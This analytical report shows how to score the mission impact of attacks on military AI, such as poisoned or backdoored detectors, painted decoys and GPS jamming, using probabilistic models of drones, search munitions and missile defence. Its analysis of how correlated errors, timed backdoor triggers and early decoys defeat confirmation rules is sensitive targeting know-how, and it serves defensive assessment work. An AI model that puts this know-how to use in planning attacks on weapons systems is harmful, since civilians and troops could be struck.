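### How FRAME scores attacks on machine learning

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes the error probability in likelihood. It scores each attack on a model from 0 to 10, based on likelihood multiplied by impact. Likelihood is the attack's feasibility multiplied by its success rate. Feasibility comes from the system owner's answers to a questionnaire, which covers matters such as how easily a particular adversary could alter the training data. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar models, with separate figures for digital and physical attacks. In such experiments, an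 evasion attack usually counts as successful if the model gives a wrong output, so the success rate is already an error probability.

For impact, the owner rates how severe wrong outputs would be, with separate questions for inputs the attacker picks, inputs that contain a trigger, a chosen subset of inputs, and all inputs. This division is consistent if the owner takes the wrong output as given and rates only the harm. An owner who gives a lower rating because wrong outputs seem unlikely counts the probability of error twice.

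The scores rank the attacks on one system but do not measure expected loss. The formula has no factor for the probability of an attempt. Shapira and colleagues rescale feasibility so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0, so feasibility is not a probability.

Shapira and colleagues count an attack's success rate twice in their example of a defence. The system ranks product reviews for an online shop, and an evasion attack on it scores 5.984, the highest of all the attacks. Retraining the model on attacked examples cuts the attack's success rate to 30%, so they multiply the old score by 0.3 to get 1.795, and the attack falls to fourth place. But the old score already included the success rate against the original model, so the 30% should have replaced that rate. The corrected score would be between 1.8, if the attack had always worked before, and 3.0, the maximum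 for a digital attack with a 30% success rate. The attack now in first place scores 2.849, so the evasion attack may still belong at the top.

The evidence for the method as a whole is mostly expert opinion. Three specialists rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across six systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. They saw the rankings before giving their ratings, and the evaluation did not compare the scores with harm from real attacks. A language model extracted the success rates from published papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

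### From one decision to a whole mission

Testers usually measure errors per decision, but a mission contains many decisions. If each decision has an error probability p and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the probability that one decision is right, and (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n are right. Suppose the drone flies over five launchers and normally misses each with probability 0.10. It then misses at least one on 41% of flights. If an attack raises the miss probability to 0.30, that share rises to 83%.

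This formula gives the right answer only if a single error is enough to cause the harm. If the mission fails only when the drone misses three or more of the five launchers, the attack raises the probability of failure from about 1% to 16%. Failure becomes about 19 times as likely, although the miss probability only triples.

Errors are often not independent after an attack. Suppose a backdoor makes the detector miss every launcher on 30% of flights and find every launcher on the rest. Each launcher still has a 0.30 chance of going unreported, and the drone still misses an average of 1.5 per flight. But it now misses all five on 30% of flights, whereas with independent errors it would miss at least one on 83% of flights and all five on only about 0.2%.

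The number n should count separate opportunities for error. Errors on 300 images of one parked lorry are correlated, so n is closer to 1 than to 300.

The factors in the chain must also cover the same period. Bryant estimates the chance that one of a system's 200 operators is an insider who would leak information. Bryant starts from 83 known cases between 1985 and 2017 in a workforce of two to three million and converts this to about one person in a million. After a tenfold allowance for undetected spies, the chance for 200 operators is 0.002. The arithmetic works only as a yearly rate, since 83 cases over 33 years is about 2.5 a year. Multiplying 0.002 by the error probability for a single flight would therefore mix a yearly probability with a per-flight one. The yearly probability should be combined with the errors on all the flights that the attack would affect.

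### Expected mission loss and what it hides

Bryant combines likelihood and consequence in a single number, expected mission loss, which is the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the share of mission capability lost if it does. A system with a 10% chance of losing 50% of its mission capability has an expected mission loss of 5%.

For a degrading attack, the share lost must be averaged over the errors that may or may not follow. In the example with one launcher, the chance that the attack is tried and succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The average loss after success is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the expected loss is again 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6%.

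Bryant prefers probabilities to ratings from 1 to 5 because people can test and combine them. An expert who gives an attack a 7% chance of success has made a specific prediction, but a disagreement over whether to rate it 3 or 4 is hard to settle. To avoid false precision, Bryant would have the expert give a range, such as 1% to 15%, that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Ranges are especially important when several probabilities are multiplied, because if each of the four in the chain could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. Bryant uses invented values in the worked example and leaves trials on real, complex systems to future research, so there is little evidence yet that probabilities lead to better decisions than ratings do.

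Even with perfect estimates, the product can be the same for very different attacks. A 5% chance of losing the whole mission and a 50% chance of losing a tenth of it both give an expected mission loss of 5%. Over 100 missions, the first attack would ruin about five, and the second would make about 50 slightly worse. A unit that flies daily reconnaissance might accept either, but the risk of total loss matters far more to a unit with one chance to find a launcher.

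Alberts and McEver (2025), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Analysis*, reject the single product for this reason. They assess each combination of probability and consequence separately and use operational judgement to decide how significant it is. Their matrix has four levels of consequence, from minor to extreme, and four bands of probability. The total loss would be very unlikely but extreme, and the smaller loss would be unlikely and probably minor, so the two remain distinct. The matrix is less precise than the product because its lowest probability band covers everything below 20%. The chance of a total loss could rise from 5% to 19% without changing its position on the matrix.

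### Where to draw the line

A mission assessment should count an attack as successful once it is in place, whether or not it causes an error. The attack is in place when the poisoned model is in service or the patterned roof is in the camera's view. Likelihood covers everything up to that point, and consequence covers the errors that follow and how much harm they cause.

This division matches people's expertise. Attack specialists can judge whether poisoned data would get past a programme's checks, but they have no special knowledge of how often the resulting model would miss a launcher at dusk. The division also fits the Cyber Table Top, which already rates impact on the assumption that the attack has succeeded. The Department of War's guide lists system susceptibility, duration and mission criticality as the factors behind impact, so a team can account for a changed error rate and how long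 it lasts within that rating. If the same detector flies a different mission, the team can rescore the consequence without reassessing the likelihood of the attack.

Separating the two has drawbacks. Most evasion attacks, such as painting a roof, are easy, so they would get a high likelihood rating and differ only in impact. Published success rates for these attacks measure errors, so they would have to count toward consequence instead of likelihood. The most serious objection is that a team may average the consequence and overlook the worst outcome. An attack with a 1% chance of causing a strike on friendly troops could then look minor. The team should therefore record the possible outcomes with their probabilities and use the average only as a supplement.

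An adversary who plants a backdoor makes a second decision when it activates the trigger. The team should count that decision in the likelihood and score the consequence for a flight on which the trigger is active. Some simulations, including one of a drone strike, build the likelihood of an attack into their runs, so a scorer who uses their results must not multiply by likelihood again.

Unlike a Cyber Table Top, which counts the model's error probability in the impact rating, a safety assessment under MIL-STD-882E should count it in the probability level, because its severity categories describe a mishap that has already happened. This applies whether an adversary or poor light causes the errors. A programme can use the same measured error rate in both assessments, but it should not mix their ratings. Combining the safety severity category with the Cyber Table Top likelihood would leave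 out the error probability, and combining the Cyber Table Top impact with the safety probability level would count it twice.

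## From detection and classification errors to engagement outcomes

Attack A, the general poisoning attack, cuts the drone's true alerts per sortie from 18 to 12 and raises its false alerts from 9.8 to 29.4, so the share of alerts that are correct falls from 65% to 29%. If the drone carries ten weapons that never miss and fires them at the first ten alerts, the attack reduces the average number of targets it destroys from 6.5 to 2.9 and raises the average number of wrong objects it hits from 3.5 to 7.1.

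### Why false alarms cost so much

Attack A lowers the detection probability by 30 percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.60, and raises the false-alarm probability by only 2 points, from 0.01 to 0.03. The rise in false alarms nevertheless reduces the share of alerts that are correct by more than the drop in detection does. That share would be 38% if only the false-alarm probability had changed, compared with 55% if only the detection probability had changed.

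The reason is that targets are rare. The drone flies over 49 non-targets for every target, so one extra point of false-alarm probability adds 9.8 false alerts, while one lost point of detection probability removes 0.2 true ones. In general,

true alerts ÷ false alerts = (targets ÷ non-targets) × (detection probability ÷ false-alarm probability)

Attack A cuts the last ratio from 90 to 20 wherever the drone flies, but its effect on the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common targets are in the area. If half of the 1,000 objects were targets, that share would fall only from 98.9% to 95.2%. A programme that tests its detector on equal numbers of targets and non-targets could therefore measure both error rates correctly and still conclude that attack A hardly matters.

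### Steps that multiply

The simplest model of an engagement is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, applied it to a search munition, a flying weapon that looks for targets on its own and destroys itself when it attacks:

P(success) = P(encounter) × P(clear view) × P(correct report) × P(kill)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With illustrative values of 0.9 for the encounter, 0.8 for a clear view and 0.8 for the kill, a detection probability of 0.90 gives a 52% chance of success. If an attack lowers detection to 0.60, the chance falls to 35%. Success falls by the same proportion as detection, one third, whatever the other values are, but the loss in percentage points depends on those values. If the munition encounters its target only one time in ten, the same attack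 lowers its chance of success from 5.8% to 3.8%, a drop that would be hard to measure in a mission-level test.

The damage is larger when several steps use the same model. Suppose one network finds the target, labels it and guides the final approach, with a 90% success rate at each step. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing all three is 73%, and poisoning that lowers each rate to 60% reduces that chance to 22%. If the network instead succeeds on the same targets at every step, the chance after poisoning is 60%.

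### Confirmation by repeated looks

A drone can usually look at an object more than once. Suppose it reports a target only after detecting it in at least three looks out of five. If the looks succeed or fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of a report is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Detection probability per look | Probability of a report |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.991 |
| 0.8 | 0.942 |
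| 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.317 |

The rule reduces the effect of small losses in a good detector's performance. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 in the probability of detection per look lowers the overall probability of detection by 5 percentage points, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers it by 18. When the probability per look is below 0.5, detection is less likely under the rule than with a single look.

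The confirmation rule has a much stronger effect on false alarms. With a false-alarm probability of 0.03 per look, three false detections in five looks are so unlikely that the drone would average 0.25 false alarms per sortie instead of 29.4. It would also find 13.7 of the 20 targets instead of 12. On these figures, the rule removes most of the harm from attack A.

These figures hold only if errors are independent from one look to the next, but the errors that an attack causes are usually correlated. If all five looks at an object succeed or fail together, the rule has no effect and the drone is back to 12 true alerts and 29.4 false ones. If the looks are fully correlated for only 5% of the non-targets, the drone raises 1.7 false alerts per sortie, nearly seven times as many as with independent errors.

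Jacques shows how munitions' errors can be correlated without any attack. In an invented example, the probability that a munition mistakes a non-target for a target is 0.05 for 60% of non-targets, 0.1 for 10% and 0.2 for 30%, which averages 0.10. But an object that one munition has already mistaken for a target is more likely to be of a confusing type, so the probability that a second munition makes the same mistake is 0.145.

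An adversary can make this much worse by laying out 20 painted patches that each trigger a false alarm on 98% of looks, while the other 960 non-targets keep their normal rate of 0.01. The drone raises about 29 false alarms on a single look, almost the same as under attack A. But a second look repeats a false alarm 66% of the time, and all 20 patches almost always pass the three-in-five rule. Two attacks with the same average false-alarm rate can therefore leave the drone with 20 false alarms or almost none after it applies the rule.

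Using a second model or sensor doesn't guarantee independence either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of simple neural networks were generally more than weakly correlated when the networks processed data from the same sensor. Combining different types of sensor helps with some natural problems. For instance, sunlight that blinds a camera doesn't affect a radar's range measurements. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this protection can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when the sensors are misaligned, which can happen while each sensor still appears healthy.

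Confirmation can also prevent attacks on real targets, because the second check sometimes rejects them. Jacques simulated two munitions that follow the same path in search of one target. Each reports a real target correctly with probability 0.8 and kills what it attacks with probability 0.8. When false attacks were rare, at 0.005 per square kilometre, requiring the second munition to confirm each target lowered the chance of success from 72% to 70%. At 0.05 per square kilometre, confirmation raised the chance from 20% to 49%.

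These results can also be read as the effect of an attack that makes false alarms ten times as common. The attack reduces the pair's success by 72% without confirmation and by 31% with it, so a team cannot score the attack until it knows whether the munitions use confirmation. Jacques assumed that the two munitions err independently at each object. If both carry the same poisoned model, the second will often confirm the first one's mistakes, and the loss will be greater than 31%.

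### A munition with one shot

A reconnaissance drone survives a false alarm and keeps searching. A search munition that attacks the wrong object is gone, along with its chance of finding a real target later. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived the probability that such a weapon attacks a real target. If targets and non-targets lie at random along its route, the result is

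P(attacks a real target) = T ÷ (T + F) × (1 − e^−(T + F))

T and F are the average numbers of true and false declarations the munition would make if it flew the whole route without attacking. The fraction is the chance that its first declaration is true, and the bracket is the chance that it makes at least one declaration.

Over the drone's search area, T is 18 and F is 9.8. The munition is almost certain to declare something, so the bracket is close to 1 and the result is 65%. Under attack A, the result falls to 29%, and the chance of attacking a wrong object rises from 35% to 71%. These percentages match the shares of correct and false alerts. In an area this full of objects, an attack that halved both T and F would not change the result.

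On a route a hundredth as long, with an average of 0.2 targets and 9.8 non-targets, most sorties end without a strike. Attack A lowers the chance of hitting a real target from 16% to 10%, a smaller proportional loss than on the longer route. It still nearly triples the chance of hitting a wrong object, from 9% to 24%.

If the munition is looking for a single target that could be anywhere on the route, the formula becomes

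P(attacks the target) = detection probability × (1 − e^−F) ÷ F

The second part is the chance that the munition reaches the target before a false alarm uses it up. The table applies the formula to the two halves of attack A, separately and together.

| Average number of non-targets on the route | No attack | Detection falls to 0.60 | False alarms rise to 0.03 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 57% | 78% | 52% |
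| 100 | 57% | 38% | 29% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

The fall in detection does most of the harm when there are 10 non-targets on the route, but the rise in false alarms does more when there are 100 or more. Jacques reports that earlier analyses found the false-attack rate to be the most critical factor for these weapons. The table suggests that this is true mainly in cluttered terrain, which fits Jacques's finding that detection matters more when false attacks are rare. The false-attack rate depends on the target as well as the sensor. A munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will encounter far fewer lookalikes than one searching for a command van near a motorway junction.

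In Jacques's calculations, the munition's success was far less sensitive to false attacks when any of many targets would do than when there was only one, because the munition often meets a real target before it meets a convincing lookalike. If only one particular launcher matters, the other vehicles count as further lookalikes.

Kish and colleagues also compared decision thresholds in a case with one target and an average of 25 non-targets. At the best threshold, the munition detected the target with probability 0.72, and it had a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 32% chance of attacking something else. A stricter threshold lowered the detection probability to 0.56 but halved the false-alarm probability, so the chance of attacking the target fell only to 48%, while the chance of attacking something else fell to 20%.

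If poisoning instead lowers detection to 0.56 and leaves the false-alarm probability unchanged, the same formulas give the munition a 42% chance of attacking the target and a 35% chance of attacking something else. A tester who measured only detection would record 0.56 for both a cautious setting and a poisoned model.

The timing of false alarms matters too. Kish and colleagues let the threshold vary during the flight and found that it should be strict early and looser near the end, when a mistaken attack gives up little remaining search. The improvement was small, at most 3.4% over the best fixed threshold. This timing implies that an adversary with a limited number of decoys would do best to place them at the start of the route.

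These models cover stationary targets and use assumed sensor characteristics. Jacques's simulations agreed with the formulas to within about 6%, which checks the mathematics but does not show how a real munition would perform.

### Failures that all interceptors share

Sending more weapons can make up for some errors. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, shows which ones. The model gives the probability K that a defence destroys one incoming warhead:

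K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

Here k is the chance that a single interceptor destroys the warhead, and n is the number of interceptors fired at it. P(track) covers everything that all n shots depend on, including finding the warhead, following it and telling it apart from a decoy. If any of these fails, every shot fails, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

More interceptors bring the expression in square brackets closer to 1, but K cannot exceed P(track). The defence stops all W warheads with probability K^W. For an 80% chance of stopping all of ten warheads, K must be at least 0.978. If P(track) is lower than that, the defence cannot reach the goal with any number of interceptors.

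A small loss in shared tracking can do more harm than a larger loss in every interceptor's chance of a kill. If a defence has a P(track) of 0.99 and fires four interceptors at each of ten warheads, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of a kill (k), it stops all ten warheads 83% of the time. If an attack on the interceptors' guidance lowers k to 0.6, the figure falls to 70%. A fifth interceptor per warhead would bring it back to 82%, but might not be available, since Wilkening regards four as a reasonable upper limit. If an attack on the shared tracking system instead lowers P(track) to 0.95, the figure falls to 55%, and even unlimited interceptors would raise it only to 60%.

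The goal of stopping every warhead makes the defence fragile. Wilkening chose this very stringent standard because the warheads might be nuclear, chemical or biological. If letting one warhead through still counted as success, the drop in P(track) would lower the chance of success from 99% to 89%, instead of from 83% to 55%.

A defence that mistakes a warhead for a decoy lets it through unopposed, while mistaking a decoy for a warhead uses up interceptors. How much the second error matters depends on how many interceptors the defence has. Suppose ten warheads arrive with 20 decoys, and the defence recognises every warhead but mistakes one decoy in ten for a warhead. At four interceptors for each of the 12 apparent warheads, it needs 48. If an attack on the classifier raises the error rate to four decoys in ten, the defence needs 72. With a stock of 100 it can still fire at every apparent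 warhead, but with 50 it runs out.

A second layer of defence helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent layers that each destroy 97% of warheads would together destroy 99.9%, and would have about a 91% chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack of that size. If a shared fault defeats both layers for just 1% of warheads, that chance falls to about 33%. Wilkening notes that there are few ways to test under realistic wartime conditions whether such shared faults are negligible.

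Installing one trained AI model on many weapons makes shared faults more likely. A poisoned model then acts like a fault in P(track), because every drone in a swarm misses the same launcher and sending more drones helps little. Wilkening's probabilities are assumptions about future systems, and the paper gives a reason to treat such estimates with caution. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles swerved unintentionally and scattered booster fragments, and US Patriot interceptors apparently had a kill probability of 0.09 to 0.25, or possibly lower, far below earlier estimates.

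### Errors that change a decision

Developers of self-driving cars also struggle to connect a detector's error rate with harm. *EPSM* (2025) points out that a system with high precision and recall may still make the errors that lead to severe accidents. Many other errors are harmless, and Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* that a sensing failure with no effect on driving safety should not count as a failure.

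Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, made this idea precise. They call a perception error safety-relevant if and only if it changes the safety decision of the software that plans the car's movements. The car either makes an emergency manoeuvre that it did not need or fails to make one that it did. Their model then estimates how often the car will crash:

crash rate = error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

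It sums this product over error types, speeds and roads. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1 divided by the crash rate.

To estimate the first factor, Oboril and colleagues ran an academic detector on 1.4 hours of driving data and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gave 12.1 errors per hour. For the second factor, they used recordings of traffic on German motorways and found that about 19.9% of severe misses would coincide with a situation in which a miss could cause a crash. Multiplying the two factors gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 25 minutes, compared with 130,000 hours between severe accidents for human drivers.

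The 25-minute MTBF means little by itself because it rests on three misses and a worst-case assumption that the car ahead was standing still. Counting three errors instead of 17 would lengthen it to a little over two hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one long miss differs in practice from many short ones, and plan to include duration in later versions.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how long errors last. It measures a missed object by the hardest braking the car would need to avoid it, and a false detection by the total speed the car would lose in braking for it. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. One detector produced fewer false car detections than another (36,239 versus 40,172) but caused about 50% more needless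 braking, because its false detections persisted for longer. Persistence also matters for weapons, since a false target that stays in view for five looks will pass a rule that requires detection in three looks out of five.

Kaul and colleagues intend these measures for finding errors that deserve closer study and warn against using them to certify safety. The filter they used to select possible collisions ignored lanes. In one of their two datasets, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the vehicle's path, so the proportion of harmless errors may be higher than they report.

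Classification errors need a different measure, because their harm depends on what the system does with each label. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, describe one that Salay and colleagues proposed, called incurred severity:

incurred severity = worst-case severity of the action chosen from the perceived scene − worst-case severity of the action chosen from the true scene

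If a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the incurred severity is probably positive when the car drives less cautiously near cyclists than near pedestrians, but it is zero when the car treats both alike.

This measure suits a weapon well. Suppose a drone may strike launchers and military lorries. If it labels a civilian bus as a lorry, it may kill the passengers. If it labels the bus as a civilian car, it does not strike, just as it wouldn't have with the right label. If it labels a launcher as a lorry, it still strikes a valid target, and Jacques does not count this kind of mix-up as a false attack either. All three mistakes lower classification accuracy equally. The launcher mistake harms the mission only if the drone is short of weapons and saves them for launchers.

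To calculate incurred severity, a team has to know how the system turns labels into actions. *PEM* (2023) concludes that no perception metric can easily cover every driving policy, because different driving styles need different things from perception. A weapon's policy consists of its engagement rules and, where a person approves each strike, the way that person checks alerts. If a commander changes the rules, the team has to rescore the same classification errors.

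The automotive figures apply less well to military AI than the definitions do. Oboril and colleagues treat errors and dangerous situations as independent, so only about one severe miss in five can cause a crash. An adversary who controls a backdoor can time every miss to occur in a dangerous situation, which would make the crash rate about five times as high for the same number of errors. If an adversary controls when a weapon's errors occur, the scorer should set the probability of a dangerous situation close to 1.

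False alarms and misses also have different consequences for weapons than for cars. Oboril and colleagues left false alarms out of their motorway example because one would have to cause more than a second of hard braking to have serious results. A single false alarm can end a search munition's mission and kill a bystander. A car can safely miss a vehicle far from its path, but a reconnaissance drone that misses a launcher has failed its task wherever the launcher is. A team therefore cannot assume that 65% to 93% of a weapon's errors are harmless.

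Car developers also rely on redundancy that an adversary can undermine. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for no more than one accident from a sensing mistake in a billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours, so they propose a majority vote among sensing systems whose errors are approximately independent. Camera and radar errors may well be approximately independent on a public road, but this is much less safe to assume in war, where the enemy can paint a vehicle to fool the cameras and jam the radar at the same time.

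### The same loss under different engagement rules

A fall in detection probability from 0.90 to 0.80 can be trivial or disastrous. The table shows its effect on several engagements, assuming that errors are independent and the false-alarm probability stays at 0.01.

| What counts as success | At 0.90 | At 0.80 | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find at least one of five launchers | 99.999% | 99.97% | 0.03% |
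| A search munition attacks a real target first, in the drone's area | 65% | 62% | 4% |
| Detect one launcher in three looks out of five | 99.1% | 94.2% | 5% |
| Detect one launcher in a single look | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Pass three steps in a row that use the same model | 73% | 51% | 30% |
| Find all five launchers | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Find all ten launchers | 35% | 11% | 69% |

The loss is small when the force has spare chances and large when every detection has to succeed. Correlated errors narrow this difference. If the detector always finds either all ten launchers or none, the attack lowers both the chance of finding at least one and the chance of finding all ten from 90% to 80%. The attack is then noticeable, rather than almost harmless, for a force that needs to find one launcher, and less damaging than the independent figures in the table suggest for a force that needs to find all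 ten.

The search munition is insensitive to this change only because its false-alarm probability stays the same. If the detection probability stayed at 0.90 and the false-alarm probability rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the munition's chance of attacking a real target first would fall from 65% to 48%.

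## From navigation errors to missed targets and lost vehicles

A strike can fail even when the detector correctly finds the launcher, because a position error can make the weapon miss. An error of 3 metres may be harmless where one of 30 metres ruins the attack, so a scorer needs a rule that relates the size of the error to whether the weapon hits.

Weapons engineers describe scatter with the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the shots fall. If a shot works whenever it lands within an effective radius R of the target, then

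P(hit) = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

A weapon with an R of 10 metres has a 94% chance of a hit when the CEP is 5 metres, 50% when it is 10 metres and 16% when it is 20 metres. A weapon with an R of 50 metres still has a 99% chance when the CEP is 20 metres. An attack that raises the CEP from 5 to 20 metres would therefore make the first weapon miss most of the time but hardly affect the second.

The formula assumes that the shots centre on the target and that the errors in the two horizontal directions follow independent bell curves of equal width. It also treats damage as complete inside R and zero outside it.

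### Scatter and offset

Some attacks widen the scatter of the shots, while others shift every shot the same way, which breaks the assumption that the shots centre on the target. The table compares the two for an R of 10 metres. In the rows with an offset, the shots scatter around the shifted point.

| CEP | Offset | One shot hits | At least one of four shots hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | None | 94% | Over 99.9% |
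| 10 m | None | 50% | 94% |
| 20 m | None | 16% | 50% |
| 5 m | 5 m | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5 m | 10 m | 41% | 88% |
| 5 m | 20 m | 0.6% | 2% |

A CEP of 20 metres and an offset of 20 metres both produce a typical miss of about 20 metres. When the shots scatter widely, some land on the target by luck and four give an even chance of a hit, but the offset puts nearly all of them in the same wrong place. An offset much smaller than R does little harm.

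An offset can also be harder to notice than scatter, because the shots form a tight group and successive position readings agree. A tester who measured scatter around the centre of the group instead of the aim point would record a CEP of 5 metres both before and after the attack. If an observer spots the offset, the crew can correct it by moving the aim point, which would not reduce scatter.

In reconnaissance, by contrast, random navigation errors can do more harm than a constant offset. Suppose a drone photographs an area in ten adjacent strips, each 100 metres wide. If a constant offset moves every strip 30 metres to the right, the drone misses only a 30-metre margin, or 3% of the area. If each strip moves 30 metres left or right at random, gaps open between some strips and the drone misses 16.5% of the area on average. Launchers in the gaps are never photographed, so missing them does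 not change the detector's probability of detecting launchers that are. The constant offset still puts every reported target 30 metres from its true position, and artillery that relies on those reports will have the same error.

### Alert limits and misleading positions

Aviation has a way to decide when a position error counts as a failure. It judges a navigation system on four properties:

- Accuracy is the size of its typical errors.
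- Integrity is how far a pilot can trust the position, including whether a warning comes in time when the system is unfit for use.
- Continuity is the chance that the service lasts through an operation that has already started.
- Availability is the share of time in which the service meets the requirements for use.

The textbook chapter *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* explains that accuracy describes errors within confidence intervals of 50% to 95%, while integrity requires bounds that errors have only a very low probability of exceeding.

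The alert limit is the largest error that an operation can tolerate. A receiver cannot measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a tiny, specified probability. The European Space Agency's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) pictures the two as circles around the aircraft. When the protection level reaches the alert limit, the system warns the user.

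| True error | The system warns | The system does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Within the alert limit | Needless interruption | Normal operation |
| Beyond the alert limit | The crew can break off | Hazardously misleading information |

Large errors can become far more common after a modest loss of accuracy. Under the same assumptions as the hit formula, the chance that an error exceeds a limit L is 2^(−(L/CEP)²). With a limit of 40 metres and a CEP of 10 metres, this chance is about 1 in 65,000. If an attack doubles the CEP to 20 metres, the chance rises to 1 in 16, roughly 4,000 times as high.

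Suppose a drone flies through a valley where a navigation error beyond 40 metres can put it into a hillside, and an attack causes such an error on one flight in 16. If the navigation system always warns in time, the drone can climb and turn back, so the unit loses about 6% of its missions but no aircraft. If the system never warns, up to 6% of flights may end in a crash. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so a rating based on accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

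The same distinction would be useful for AI outputs in general. If fog makes a drone's detector unreliable and the detector reports this, the drone loses a search. If the detector keeps reporting an empty road instead, a convoy may be led into an ambush. For every attack that degrades performance, an assessment team could ask whether the system would warn that its output was no longer usable.

The rest of the aviation scheme is harder to transfer. An alert limit sets a maximum size for an error, and a wrong label has no size, although a team could set a limit on something it can count, such as no more than 6 missed targets out of 20. A protection level needs a trustworthy bound on rare errors. Engineers can calculate that bound for satellite navigation from known faults and long records of signal behaviour, but they have no comparable list of faults for a neural network under attack.

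A confidence score is a poor substitute for an error bound because it only estimates whether an output is correct, and Obadinma and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the score without changing the label. ESA also describes a common practice of making the integrity check completely independent of the parts it checks. A model's own confidence score isn't independent of the model. A separate sensor or a simple physical check, such as whether a vehicle could have moved the reported distance in a second, comes closer.

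A system that warns more readily also interrupts more operations. An adversary who can trigger warnings at will could keep a drone on the ground without causing any navigation errors.

### Jammed munitions in Ukraine

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals that a weapon uses to find its position. It acts on a radio receiver, not a trained model, so it is only an analogue for an attack on AI. The comparison is useful because a jammed weapon keeps flying but misses more often, and hit rates for such weapons are available from the war in Ukraine.

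The best-known figures concern Excalibur, a US artillery shell that steers by GPS. Its hit rate fell from 70% when it first arrived in Ukraine to 6% by August 2023, according to *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* by Jack Watling and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute (full text on The Republic of Agora, 2025). At 70%, a unit would need about 1.4 shells per hit, compared with about 17 at 6%.

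The speed of the fall is less certain. Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, testimony to the US Congress, gives the same two percentages but says the fall took six weeks, while Defense One (2024) quotes Patt as saying it took a few months. Patt credits Watling for the figures, so the testimony is not independent confirmation. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over several months, so six weeks looks too short. The Ukrainian study also cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells later on and that many went unobserved, so the 6% should not be read as a precise rate.

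Watling and Sylvia attribute most of the early misses to wrong coordinates from the people calling for fire, which offset the aim point from the target. The shell's specification supports this. Molinelli (2025), in *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test*, gives a CEP as low as 2 metres, which would put almost every shell within 10 metres of its aim point. If a hit means landing within 10 metres of the target, scatter alone could not explain a 30% miss rate. Jamming would have had to raise the CEP to about 33 metres to produce a 6% hit rate by scatter alone.

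The formula works less well for JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes concerns in leaked US documents that jamming was making some of these bombs miss. The Post reports misses in early 2023 ranging from 65 feet (20 metres) to about three-quarters of a mile (1.2 kilometres). A single bell curve would rarely produce both distances, so the bombs probably faced very different amounts of jamming. An average CEP would describe few of them well.

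Small errors mattered when the target was small. Jamming could make HIMARS rockets miss by 50 feet (15 metres) or more, and a Ukrainian official told the Post that a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge lands in the water if it is off by 10 metres. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked instead for unguided cluster rockets, which can hit targets across a wide area even with poor aim. In the formula, this request meant a larger R, because Ukraine could not restore the CEP.

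These hit rates changed quickly in both directions. JDAM received a more jam-resistant guidance system in May 2023. Its hit rate reached a low in July as Russia added countermeasures, but was above 60% for much of the year. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 small-diameter bombs hit their targets, but a ground-launched version proved ineffective. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*, manufacturers upgraded the ground-launched version, and it was test-fired 19 times before its planned return in 2025.

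Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using Excalibur even before the United States ended deliveries, partly because it took more preparation than an ordinary shell. Molinelli reported in December 2025 that its makers had since tested a variant with its own target seeker. Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* describes another design, from 2026, that should stay precise without GPS and that the Army wants in service by fiscal 2030. No combat hit rates for either seem to be public.

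Russian glide bombs went through a similar cycle. In February 2025, UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise* relayed a Forbes report that jamming was forcing Russia to drop significantly more bombs for the same results. Texty.org.ua (2026), in *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate*, found from satellite images that accuracy had recovered. It attributed this to antennas that have 16 elements instead of four and can better separate satellite signals from ground-based interference.

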